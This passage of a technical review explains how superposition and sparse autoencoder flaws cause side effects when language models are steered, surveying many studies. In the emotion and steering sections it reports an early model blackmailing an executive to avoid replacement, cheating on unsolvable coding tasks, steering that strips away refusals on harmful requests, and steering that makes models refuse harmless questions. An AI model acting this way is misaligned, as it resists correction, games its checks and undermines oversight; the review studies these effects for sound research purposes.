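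If superposition does occur, simple geometry gives the side effects of an intervention. Write the activation as a sum of feature directions, h = Σ fⱼwⱼ, where fⱼ is the strength of feature j and wⱼ is its direction, with length 1. The simplest way for a later component to read feature i is to take the dot product with wᵢ. For directions of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so

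wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ cos θᵢⱼ, summed over all j other than i

The first term is the true value, and the sum is interference. Steering feature k with strength a adds awₖ to the activation, which gives

wᵢ·(h + awₖ) = wᵢ·h + a cos θᵢₖ

Each feature's readout shifts by a times the cosine of the angle between its direction and the target's, regardless of what the feature means or whether it is present. The target's own readout therefore rises by a, and only the readouts of features perpendicular to the target stay the same.

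Three features can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that also appears in the trained toy models. The cosine between any two of them is −0.5, so steering feature 1 by one unit lowers the readouts of features 2 and 3 by 0.5 each.

Ablation spreads in the same way. Suppose only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, so that h = w₂. The readout along direction 1 is −0.5, which is pure interference. Removing direction 1 means subtracting this component, which leaves

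h′ = w₂ + 0.5w₁

and the readout of feature 2 falls from 1 to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Feature 1 was absent, so the ablation had nothing to remove, and it still cost feature 2 a quarter of its strength. A researcher who knew the true value of feature 1 could subtract exactly that much and do no harm. But the raw readout mixes the true value with interference, so the researcher has to estimate it.

### Small shifts in a large space

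A language model's activations have far more dimensions than a plane, so feature directions can overlap much less. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/4,096, so a typical cosine is about 1/64, or 0.016, in size. Pushing the activations by 10 along one feature's direction then shifts the readout of each of the other features by about 0.16, up or down.

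That is small for any one feature but large in total. If the layer stores a million features, the squared shifts add up to about 24,400, compared with 100 for the target. Arranging the directions better would hardly help. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the total squared overlap of d directions in m dimensions. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, even the best arrangement has a typical cosine only 0.2 per cent below that of random directions.

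The sum overstates the harm, because a single vector of length 10 produces all million shifts. The input to a later component that responds to one random direction would change by only about 0.16.

Thresholds can remove much of the remaining interference. In the 120-degree example, steering feature 1 by 1 when no other feature is present gives readouts of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns both negative values into zero. A negative offset also removes small positive interference, but it weakens features that are present. Thresholds prevent interference only in the readouts of absent features. If feature 2 is present at strength 1, steering feature 1 by 1 lowers feature 2's readout to 0.5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

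Thresholds also become less effective as the push grows. Suppose each of the million features counts as present once its readout exceeds 0.5. If the feature directions are random, a push of 10 would raise about 700 absent features above the threshold, and a push of 20 would raise about 55,000. In this simple model, doubling the strength of a push could turn almost invisible collateral effects into widespread ones.

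A small perturbation can also get past the thresholds if it pushes many overlapping features the same way. Elhage and colleagues constructed such perturbations for their toy networks, each at most a tenth the size of an average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these perturbations.

### Why related features overlap more

A feature's closest neighbours can be much closer to it than random directions would be. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) examined refusal-related entries in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with a dictionary of 65,536 entries, and found an average cosine of 0.547 between each of them and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary. The nearest of 65,536 random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would typically have a cosine of about 0.09. Pushing the model's activations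 by 10 along one of these entries would therefore also move them by about 5.5 along its nearest neighbour, instead of 0.9.

Elhage and colleagues found a possible reason for such crowding in the toy models. When two features tended to occur together, training made their directions perpendicular if there was room, placed them side by side if there was less, and merged them into one if there was less still. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

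Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the synthetic features with words from Wikipedia. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each stretch of text and trained the same kind of network to compress and restore these records. Words that occur together ended up close together, and the names of the months formed a circle. The overlap was partly useful. For example, "December" often appears near "Christmas", so when "December" raises the readout of "Christmas", the higher readout is usually correct.

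Sharing also requires smaller weights. Keeping d features apart in m dimensions and filtering out the interference takes a total squared weight of about d, whereas an arrangement that relies on the features' correlations needs only about m. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200. In the experiments, words formed clear clusters by meaning at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800. The clusters returned when the researchers penalised large weights, as developers commonly do when training language models.

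*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which reflects real relations in the data. For example, steering a model towards December may also steer it somewhat towards Christmas, and removing this overlap might also remove something the model uses to predict text.

Overlap also causes effects between features with unrelated meanings. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) steered small language models along one dictionary direction and found output shifts associated with unrelated features. The shifts were larger when the cosine similarity between the two features' directions was higher.

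Training may also spread changes through overlap between features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Minegishi and colleagues on why fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make its other answers harmful. From a mixed set of secure and insecure examples, the experimenters removed the half closest to toxic features, and the number of misaligned outputs from Gemma-2 2B fell from 87 to 57. Removing as many examples at random helped less, but a filter based on a language model's judgement worked about as well as the feature-based one. Overlap cannot fully explain the harmful answers, given how many misaligned outputs remained.

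### What sparse autoencoders fix and what they leave

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the feature directions and estimate how strongly each feature is present:

z = σ(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here σ is a function with a threshold, such as ReLU; z holds the estimated strengths, most of them zero; each column of D is a candidate feature direction; ĥ is the reconstruction; and b and c are the autoencoder's learned offsets. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that the resulting features were easier to interpret than directions from other methods, and concluded that this approach can resolve superposition.

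The method handles the two-neuron example because its directions need not line up with neurons. It also allows more features than dimensions, and its thresholds filter out some interference when it estimates the features' strengths. But it finds directions by optimising for good reconstruction and sparsity, and the directions that best meet these goals are not always the ones the model uses.

Reconstruction is also incomplete. The dictionaries that Anthropic built for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. For a layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the unexplained share as dictionaries grew. The curve levels off at 18.6 per cent, though this limit lies beyond the sizes they tested. If a researcher edits the reconstruction and substitutes it for the original activation, the model also loses everything that the dictionary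 missed. Adding only the edit to the original activation avoids this loss, but leaves unchanged any part of the target that the dictionary missed.

Another problem is feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides one feature among several entries. Splitting can reveal real detail, but it also happens when there is none to find. Makelov and colleagues constructed data with exactly two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries scored better on the usual training objective than the best dictionary with two. In the language model GPT-2 small, they found a binary property spread over at least ten entries, most of which were active on different prompts. Intervening on one such entry would change only a fraction of the intended cases. A smaller dictionary can cause the opposite error by merging features that tend to occur together.

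In feature absorption, an entry for a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that have the feature, because a more specific entry already represents it there. Suppose the perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ represent "begins with S" and the word "short". A faithful dictionary has the entries w₁ and w₂, and needs both to represent "short". A dictionary with the entries w₁ and w₁ + w₂ needs only the second. It reconstructs everything equally well with fewer active entries, so training with a sparsity penalty favours it.

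This causes two problems for interventions. Removing the first entry to get rid of "begins with S" has no effect on "short". Steering with the second entry adds "begins with S" along with "short". This collateral effect comes entirely from the dictionary, since the model's own directions do not overlap.

Shi and colleagues describe a case of this kind that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. One entry was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which activated a separate entry for that word instead. Ablating the "short" entry reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 on its internal score, while no other entry changed it by more than 0.5.

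Dictionaries also differ between training runs. Leask and colleagues trained two with 3,072 entries each on the same activations, and 94 per cent of the entries in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At that threshold, the two entries are about 45 degrees apart, so a push of 10 along one would move the activations 7 along the other and about 7.1 at right angles to it. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the entries that recur across runs carry most of the useful signal, while the unstable ones tend to describe rare surface patterns. Researchers could therefore reduce the mismatch by training several dictionaries and targeting only entries that recur.

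Standard scores detect these faults poorly. Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with some parts frozen at their random starting values, or with directions that could barely move. These versions scored 0.87 on an interpretability test, against 0.90 for normal ones, and slightly higher than normal ones on a causal editing test. A stricter test on a known mechanism in GPT-2 small did distinguish a frozen dictionary from trained ones. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, similarly found that designs with better reconstruction and sparsity do not necessarily extract features with a single meaning any better.

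### Crowded features are easier to steer

Khan and colleagues tested whether the geometry of a dictionary predicts how strongly each feature must be steered to have an effect. They took 100 features related to refusal from the dictionary with 65,536 entries and steered Gemma-2-2B along each one, at strengths of up to 20, on 100 prompts from a safety benchmark. For each feature, they recorded the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Eleven features never produced that increase. For the other 89, they compared the recorded strength with how crowded the feature's surroundings were in the dictionary.

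Features with directions more similar to those of their neighbours needed weaker steering. The required strength had a rank correlation of −0.435 with a feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours, and −0.404 with its cosine similarity to the single nearest neighbour. Interference would explain this if the neighbours also promote refusal, because steering one feature would then activate several that promote it. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were indeed about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

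The relationship is useful for ranking features, but it did not predict the strength needed. It was stronger in Gemma-2-9B, at −0.546, and weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. It disappeared in the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B and among the features that responded in Qwen3-8B. The researchers measured only refusal, using a keyword test that found just 57.5 per cent of the refusals an independent judge identified.

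Khan and colleagues left off-target effects for future work. Steering crowded features may not cause more of these effects than steering isolated ones. More neighbours move along with a crowded feature, but it also needs a smaller push, and the two effects might cancel. For example, steering a crowded feature by 2 shifts a neighbour at a cosine of 0.6 by 1.2, and steering an isolated feature by 5 also shifts a neighbour at a cosine of 0.24 by 1.2. However, cosine similarity has proved a weak guide to which side effects appear.

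If overlapping directions and targets that mix features cause much of the collateral damage, cleaner dictionaries should reduce it. Suppose a dictionary entry is wₖ + εwⱼ, the intended direction plus some of another feature's. Adding a times this entry moves feature j by aε more than adding a times wₖ would. A better dictionary can remove this extra movement, but not the a cos θⱼₖ caused by the overlap between the two directions in the model itself. It also would not prevent side effects that remain even when features are perfectly separated.

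Researchers could test the prediction by steering one behaviour with each of two dictionaries, adjusting the strengths until the behaviour changes by the same amount, and comparing the side effects. They would first have to define "cleaner", because different measures can disagree. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, nested parts of the dictionary are trained to reconstruct activations on their own. This design cut a measure of absorption in Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05, but on synthetic data with 3,200 known directions it recovered only 0.03 per cent of them, while the TopK design recovered 99.9 per cent.

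## Shared features and the side effects of hitting the right target

Steering one feature could have side effects in later layers even if a dictionary separated the model's features perfectly and their directions were all perpendicular, because several components in those layers may use that feature. Similarly, blocking EGFR to treat cancer causes a rash because skin cells also use that receptor.

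### One feature with several readers

Imagine a model with a feature for formality, F, and three later components that read it. One sets the tone of an answer, one its length and one how cautiously the model words it. The length component also reads the complexity of the question, C, and the caution component reads the risk in the request, R:

tone = F

length = 0.5F + C

caution = 0.4F + R

Steering formality up by 2 doesn't change C or R, because all the directions are perpendicular. It still raises tone by 2, length by 1 and caution by 0.8. A developer who wanted a more formal register also gets longer answers with more warnings, even though the intervention changed only the formality feature.

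Now let the directions for formality and risk overlap slightly, with a cosine of 0.1. The same push raises the readout of R by 0.2, so caution rises by 1.0 instead of 0.8. In general, if the component behind behaviour B gives feature j the weight rⱼ, steering feature k with strength a changes B by

ΔB = a rₖ + a Σ rⱼ cos θⱼₖ, summed over all j other than k

The first term is the on-target side effect, and the sum is the off-target effect of overlap. Removing superposition would set every cosine to zero, which would remove the sum but not the first term. In the example, this would remove 0.2 of the 1.0. Real components are nonlinear, so the formula is only an approximation, but they can reuse a feature just as easily.

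Sharing features in this way is useful to a language model. Formal letters tend to be longer and more hedged than casual messages, so a model can use a text's formality to predict its length, hedging and other properties. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training or steering a model against giving in to unsupported objections can damage its ability to accept good arguments. The two behaviors probably share features, since the model changes its answer in both.

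### Telling shared use from overlap

One test is to make the two directions perpendicular and steer again. If the side effect came from their overlap, it should disappear. If it persists, a later component may be using the target feature. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pair of perpendicular directions that both control refusal. Ablating either one changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

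Persistence alone does not prove shared use, because researchers can only estimate the model's directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. With ten random vectors per trait, the average change in the steering effect was always below 0.2 standard deviations, which is negligible. Since quite different vectors steer equally well, researchers can't tell from successful steering which of them matches the direction the model uses. Two estimated vectors can therefore be perpendicular even if the model's own directions overlap.

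Another test is whether the side effects are asymmetric. The cosine between A and B is the same in both directions, so if overlap is the cause, and each behaviour depends mainly on its own feature, steering A should move B the same way that steering B moves A. Reversing the push should also reverse the side effect. Neither has to hold under shared use. In the example, formality raises caution, but a push on caution further downstream need not make the answer more formal. Asymmetry does not rule out more complicated kinds of overlap, such as one involving a third feature.

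The most informative test traces how steering formality increases caution. A researcher could steer formality but give the caution component the unsteered value of F, leaving everything else unchanged. If the extra caution disappears while the tone stays formal, the caution component was responding to formality itself. Restoring only R instead would show how much of the extra caution came from overlap. This test requires reliable directions for both features and a known component that uses them, which are hard to obtain with current methods.

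### Personality directions after orthogonalisation

Psychologists often describe personality by five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) used texts labelled high or low in each trait to build a steering direction for it in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They steered each model toward the high and low ends of each trait and asked it questions from a personality interview. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits, and they measured each effect as the difference in scores between steering high and steering low.

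The original directions overlapped substantially. Bhandari and colleagues compared them with several adjusted sets, including one whose five directions were exactly perpendicular to each other. In Llama, the original and perpendicular sets both shifted the target trait by an average of 3.1 points. The largest shift in a non-target trait, averaged over the five directions, fell only from 3.1 points with the original set to 2.9 with the perpendicular one. In Ministral, it fell from 2.6 to 2.2. Steering Llama's openness with the perpendicular set raised openness by 2.9 points and extraversion by 3.0, and lowered neuroticism by 3.0.

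This is less conclusive than it looks, because the adjustment makes the new directions perpendicular to each other but not to the original ones. For example, if two directions are 60 degrees apart (cosine 0.5), the method turns each one 15 degrees outwards. Each new direction is then 75 degrees from the other original direction (cosine 0.26), so about half of the overlap remains. If the original directions were closer than the new ones to what the model uses, the test removed only part of the suspected cause.

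Another of their methods avoids this problem for one trait. It adjusts the directions one after another, so the last one is perpendicular to the original directions of the other four. In Llama, the last direction still moved some other trait by at least 1.89 points, whichever trait came last. But this method distorted the directions badly. For example, steering towards conscientiousness now lowered it by 3.0 points.

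*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) made the more direct correction by removing, at every layer, the part of one behaviour's vector that lay along another behaviour's direction. The corrected vector still produced its target behaviour, and the other behaviour could still be induced. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reached a similar result without any correction. Its vectors for five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, persistence and deference, were almost perpendicular, with a largest cosine of 0.086. They still affected one another's target behaviours, apparently because different vectors caused the same general change in how actively the agent behaved.

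The asymmetry test gives less support. In Llama's perpendicular set, the two effects in every pair of traits had the same sign, though their sizes often differed. For example, openness moved neuroticism by −3.0, while neuroticism moved openness by −1.4. In most pairs, the traits people usually admire rose together and neuroticism fell. A shared feature could explain this, but so could the scoring, if GPT-4o-mini tends to rate a pleasant answer as open, agreeable and calm. Bhandari and colleagues used no human raters and did not trace how the effects arose.

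Ministral's neuroticism direction shows why an intervention's effect on its target needs checking as well as its side effects. After orthogonalisation, it changed neuroticism by only −0.13 points but extraversion by −1.13. Steering any of the other four traits moved neuroticism by at least 1.5 points. The neuroticism vector missed its target, so its side effects are weak evidence of what a neuroticism feature does.

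How much the directions overlap also depends on how researchers extract them. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found nearly perpendicular directions for the same five traits. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trained its trait vectors in sequence, and the text stayed coherent at strengths where adding independently trained vectors together made it incoherent. Some of the interference reported in the literature is therefore probably avoidable.

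### Emotion directions that move many behaviours

The clearest asymmetry comes from a study of emotion. Psychologists often place emotions on two dimensions: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) derived a direction for each from labelled text and made the two perpendicular. They then steered along these directions on 130 emotionally neutral prompts and used a separate model to score the output from 1 to 5.

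Pushing towards pleasant emotions raised arousal by 0.49 points, almost as much as the 0.50 from pushing arousal itself. Pushing towards unpleasant emotions also raised arousal, by 0.22. Steering arousal hardly changed valence. Simple overlap between valence and arousal explains neither result, because opposite pushes should then have opposite side effects, and steering arousal should also change valence. The pattern matches human language. Sun and colleagues point out that people rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones.

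The same two directions also affected refusal and sycophancy in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen models. Lowering arousal raised the refusal rate on OKTest, a set of harmless questions, from 20 to 86 per cent. Raising arousal cut the refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87 to 5 per cent. Nine random controls had little effect. Higher arousal also made the models more sycophantic, so a developer who lowered arousal to reduce sycophancy could also make a model refuse more harmless questions.

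Sun and colleagues propose that these effects arise through the answer's opening words. Words that typically open a refusal, such as "sorry" and "can't", differ in valence and arousal from words that open a compliant answer, such as "sure". Steering emotion would then change the odds of these words directly, and the rest of the answer would follow from the opening. If that is right, the side effect passes through the step that selects words, which uses the target, and the components that assess whether a request is harmful may play no part.

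In a larger model, steering affects more consequential behaviour. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters feeling that emotion, and averaged its activations on those stories to get a vector for the emotion. Steering with these vectors influenced which of two activities the model said it would prefer. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, by an average of 212 points, while "hostile" lowered it by 303.

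Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes tests in which the model acts as an email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced. An early version of the model blackmailed an executive in 22 per cent of runs, though the released version rarely does. Steering towards "desperate" increased the blackmail rate and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Steering with the same vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly.

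Increasing desperation sometimes led to more cheating without any emotional language in the text, while reducing calm led to both cheating and outbursts in capital letters. A developer who checked only the tone of the output could therefore miss the cheating, which is the more serious side effect.

These experiments do not isolate single features. Similar emotions have similar vectors, so steering towards "desperate" also steers towards related emotions, which may cause some of the effects. The case for shared use rests more on Sofroniew and colleagues' explanation than on these experiments. They argue that representing how a person in a story feels helps a model predict what that person will do next. A desperate character may beg, cheat or threaten depending on the situation, and a feature that helps predict all of these actions will affect all of them when someone steers it. According to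 *The geometry of yes*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the research, suppressing positive emotions made the model less sycophantic but also harsher.

### Why concise answers seem less expert

In the first version of their study of style prompts, Cho and colleagues asked three models to answer in one of 12 styles. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, compared each answer with one written without a style instruction and chose the one that showed a given quality more strongly. Answers from models told to be concise won only 25.6 per cent of the comparisons for expertise and 23.2 per cent for helpfulness, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

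The models were prompted, not steered with a vector, so an impure vector cannot be the cause, though overlap inside the model still could be. The asymmetry test does not settle whether it is, since models told to be expert also became less concise, winning 42.5 per cent of the comparisons on conciseness. Answer length could also explain the effect, because prompts for expertise usually made answers longer and the judge may partly treat length as a sign of expertise.

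Other pairs are asymmetric. Telling a model to be expert made it seem more efficient, with a win rate of 66.0 per cent, but telling it to be efficient made it seem less expert, with a win rate of little more than a third. Cho and colleagues suggest that expertise also makes answers efficient, while forced efficiency makes them less deep. "Efficient" may also have meant different things as an instruction and as a criterion. The instruction mostly produced shorter answers, but the criterion seems to have favoured answers that packed in more information. An asymmetry between two labels is weak evidence about features unless each label refers to the same feature in both roles.

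### Error or correct inference?

Suppose that in human writing, concise answers come less often from experts. In an invented example, experts write half of all answers, and 20 per cent of their answers are concise, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else's. Experts then write only 25 per cent of the concise answers (0.1 out of 0.4). A model trained to predict text should therefore predict less expert content after a concise opening, because ignoring the connection would make its predictions worse.

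On this view the coupling is correct and the intervention worked as intended, because the developer asked for concise text and got the kind of text that is usually concise. *PERSONA* (2026) interprets one of its results similarly. Its vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in similar directions, probably because writers often describe anxious people as distracted or clumsy. Here a learned association appears as overlap between directions, so overlap and shared use are not always clearly distinct.

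The opposite view is that a developer who makes an answer shorter has provided no evidence about its writer. A doctor whose editor allows only fifty words knows as much medicine as before. When a model reads a concise text, the concision is evidence about who wrote it, so the model's association between the two can be accurate. But it is a mistake for the model to apply that association to an instruction to be concise and lower the quality of its answer. This view seems to describe better what most developers want.

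If the coupling is an error, a better dictionary might help by offering a narrower target. It might have one feature for text that is short because the writer was careless and another for text that an expert has edited down. Feature splitting, usually a nuisance, would be useful here. But this would work only if the model represents that difference and the components that produce expert content don't respond to the narrower feature as they do to the broader one.

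If the coupling is a correct inference, a cleaner concision direction will only reproduce it more accurately. The developer then has to specify expertise as well, or change how later components respond to concision. Cho and colleagues tried specifying both by adding an expertise vector to Llama-3-8B while prompting it to be concise. The win rate for expertise rose from 28 to 66 per cent, but the win rate for concision fell from 81 to 37. Prompting for both qualities did slightly better, at 71 per cent for expertise and 48 for concision. Other pairs were easier to combine. For example, adding an empathy vector to a model prompted to be curious raised its win rates for both.

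Removing what two traits share can also damage the target. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), earlier work by Bhandari and others, found that strict orthogonality reduced the links between traits but made steering much less effective. Its explanation is that the shared part carries structure the model needs for coherent text. In their later study, steering kept its strength but fluency suffered. For openness, the two pushes scored about 4.4 and 2.8 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 5.0 and 3.8 in the earlier work.

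Whether finer features do better is still largely untested for personality. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) steered the five traits through combinations of latent features, one trait at a time. It also proposed a benchmark covering all five traits to measure the size of the expected shifts in the other four.

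## Steering one direction and what else it moves

If features overlap or are shared, steering should change more than its target, but this doesn't tell us how much more. For years, few researchers measured these side effects. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a forum post from 2024, reports that steering often made models much worse, and that many papers either left out the damage or used measurements that understated it. Several larger comparisons appeared in 2026.

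### How researchers make and apply a direction

The simplest recipe is a difference of means at one layer, as in the earlier example of terse and wordy answers:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

A learned direction comes from training. The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts v, for instance until the steered model gives a high probability to a set of example answers. Sparse autoencoders supply ready-made directions, one for each dictionary entry. Whatever the source, the usual way to apply a direction is to add it:

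h′ = h + αv

Here α is the strength. The researcher also chooses the layer, and whether to add the vector at every token or only at some.

The examples used to compute a steering direction matter as much as the method. Yang and colleagues used 72 pairs of answers for each concept. Both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, so the topic largely cancels out of the difference. But the language model that wrote the answers was told to put including or avoiding the concept ahead of coherence, and including an unrelated concept probably hurts coherence more than avoiding it does. The resulting direction may therefore contain a little incoherence along with the concept, which could explain some of the loss of fluency under steering.

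A steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the activations it acts on. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, report an average activation length of 26.7 for Llama-3.2-3B and 103.7 for Qwen. If v has length 1, a strength of 20 is a push of 75 per cent of the average activation length in Llama and 19 per cent in Qwen. Vitenko avoided this problem by making the push proportional to the activation. Ong and colleagues multiply the strength by a scale factor for each layer.

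Even interventions of equal size can have different effects. The fairest way to compare two methods is to set their strengths so that both change the target by the same amount, or to plot side effects against the change in the target over many strengths.

### Steering against prompting

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues used a test suite called SteerScope to compare 23 methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Nineteen of the methods change activations. The other four are baselines, two using different kinds of prompt and two using different kinds of further training.

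SteerScope has 15 measures: one for whether the concept appears in the answer, eleven for side effects, and three for transfer to other languages and dependence on the training examples. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored answers from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept and for two of the side-effect measures, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The other nine side-effect measures come from benchmarks of ability and safety, in areas such as mathematics and truthfulness.

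Side effects generally grew as steering expressed the concept more strongly. The simple baseline, Prompt Steering, has a language model write a short instruction for each concept and puts it before the question. On both models, any activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than Prompt Steering also had larger side effects overall.

The table shows part of the trade-off for the larger model on 50 concepts in English. Each method is used at the strength Yang and colleagues selected for it, and all figures are changes on the scale from 0 to 2.

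| Method | Source of the change | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | Instruction written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Simple Prompt Steering | One fixed instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | Learned directions at every layer | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| HyperSteer | Vector generated from a description | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| DiffMean | Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
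| SAE | One dictionary entry | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Random | Difference between random groups | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The dictionary entry did worst of the real methods, losing more relevance than it gained in concept. Methods that learn from the effect of steering mostly did better than those that derive a direction from the activations. A-PSR, the best activation method here, also varies its steering strength from token to token. Its training uses the same written instructions as Prompt Steering, so its success is partly due to prompting.

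Prompts also have side effects. The fixed instruction told the model to bring in the concept even where it made no sense, and relevance fell by half a point. With both prompting and steering, some of the lost relevance comes from mentioning the concept as intended, because an answer about bread that keeps mentioning bridges is less relevant.

A-PSR scores higher than Prompt Steering on an older benchmark, which takes the harmonic mean of the three judged scores, but does worse on the broader set of measures. On the 9-billion-parameter model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.30 points over all 500 concepts and worsened SteerScope's composite of eleven side effects by 0.12. The table shows relevance and fluency falling by only 0.10 and 0.05 of their range. If those losses are typical, the other nine measures must have worsened by about 0.13 of their range on average, and a developer who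 checked only relevance and fluency would have missed most of the damage.

The side effects were worse when the questions were not in English. On the smaller model, DiffMean expressed concepts about as well when the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare.

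*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), an earlier comparison, also favoured prompting overall. Steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, against about 80 and 88 for prompted ones. Steering matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits and misaligned behaviour, but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge. One argument for steering is its performance on such traits. Another is finer control, since a developer can increase a vector's strength by a tenth but would find it hard to adjust a prompt that precisely.

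### How far the SteerScope result depends on its design

Yang and colleagues divide each drop in score by that score's range, and reverse the sign where a lower score is better. The composite is the plain average of the eleven losses, so 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. An improvement counts as a negative loss, so a method that lowers the mathematics score by 20 points and raises the truthfulness score by 20 gets the same composite as one that changes neither.

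Equal weights may not suit a developer who cares far more about mathematics than about social bias. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often some other method beat Prompt Steering on both the concept and the side effects. When all weightings were equally likely, this happened in fewer than 0.2 per cent of draws on either model. When the draws put most of the weight on a few measures, the share rose to 11 per cent on the small model and 8 per cent on the larger one. The result therefore depends little on the weights, unless a developer cares about only one or two measures.

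Prompt Steering does not beat every other method, even though none beats it on both measures. A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly, and a developer who needs that may accept its worse result on the other measure.

The choice of layer is more worrying. Every method that acts at a single place acted at layer 20, because three of the methods had been trained there. Another layer might suit some methods better. Layer 20 is also 77 per cent of the way through the small model but 48 per cent through the larger one, so differences between the two models may partly reflect this difference in depth. Each point on a method's curve also uses one strength for all 500 concepts. Features need different strengths, as Khan and colleagues found for refusal, so a shared strength will be too strong for some concepts and too weak for others.

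Damage can also be harder to detect in small models, since a model that already fails a test cannot get much worse at it. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026), the small Gemma model scored zero on school mathematics before steering, largely because it ignored the required answer format, and zero afterwards. Yang and colleagues suspect a similar floor in their small model, where the ranking of methods varied more from one side effect to another than it did in the larger model. It is unknown whether prompting keeps its advantage in models many times this size.

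### Entanglement between safety behaviours

Averages over many abilities say little about which behaviours move together. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, examined this for behaviours that matter to safety, using 18 datasets in nine areas. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods. The targets were two kinds of hallucination, two kinds of social bias, and refusal, which they weakened to see how fragile it was. Two numbers summarise each intervention:

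effectiveness = average of (steered − unsteered) / (1 − unsteered), over the target's datasets

entanglement = √(average of (steered − unsteered)²), over all other datasets

Effectiveness is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that steering closes. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as 0.5, while raising one from 0.40 to 0.45 counts as 0.08. Entanglement is the root mean square of the score changes on datasets outside the target. Because the changes are squared, gains and losses cannot cancel as they do in SteerScope, and one large change counts for more than several small ones with the same total. With ten such datasets, entanglement is 3 if every score moves by 3 points, but 9.5 if one moves by 30 and the rest don't change. Sampling noise also raises entanglement, so even an intervention that did nothing would score above zero.

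Reasoning changed little, with entanglement below 2 per cent in every case. Moral and political judgement and social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands, changed most, by more than 10 per cent in Llama and about 5 per cent in the other two models. Some side effects were hard to foresee. Steering against one kind of hallucination made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning statements and Llama with right-leaning ones. Across the hallucination experiments, political answers shifted by up to 28 per cent to the left and 25 per cent to the right. In Qwen, reducing one kind of bias could worsen the other.

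Comparing methods that pursue the same goal helps separate off-target from on-target effects, as it does with drugs. Of two methods that targeted unsupported claims in Llama, one reduced a related problem, answers that contradict the supplied text, and the other made it worse. This side effect looks off-target because it depended on the vector, not the goal. Weakening refusal, by contrast, tended to increase sycophancy across methods and models, which suggests that the two behaviours share something. Siu and colleagues hypothesise that superposition explains entanglement in general, but their measurements cannot distinguish superposition from shared use.

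### Three kinds of specificity

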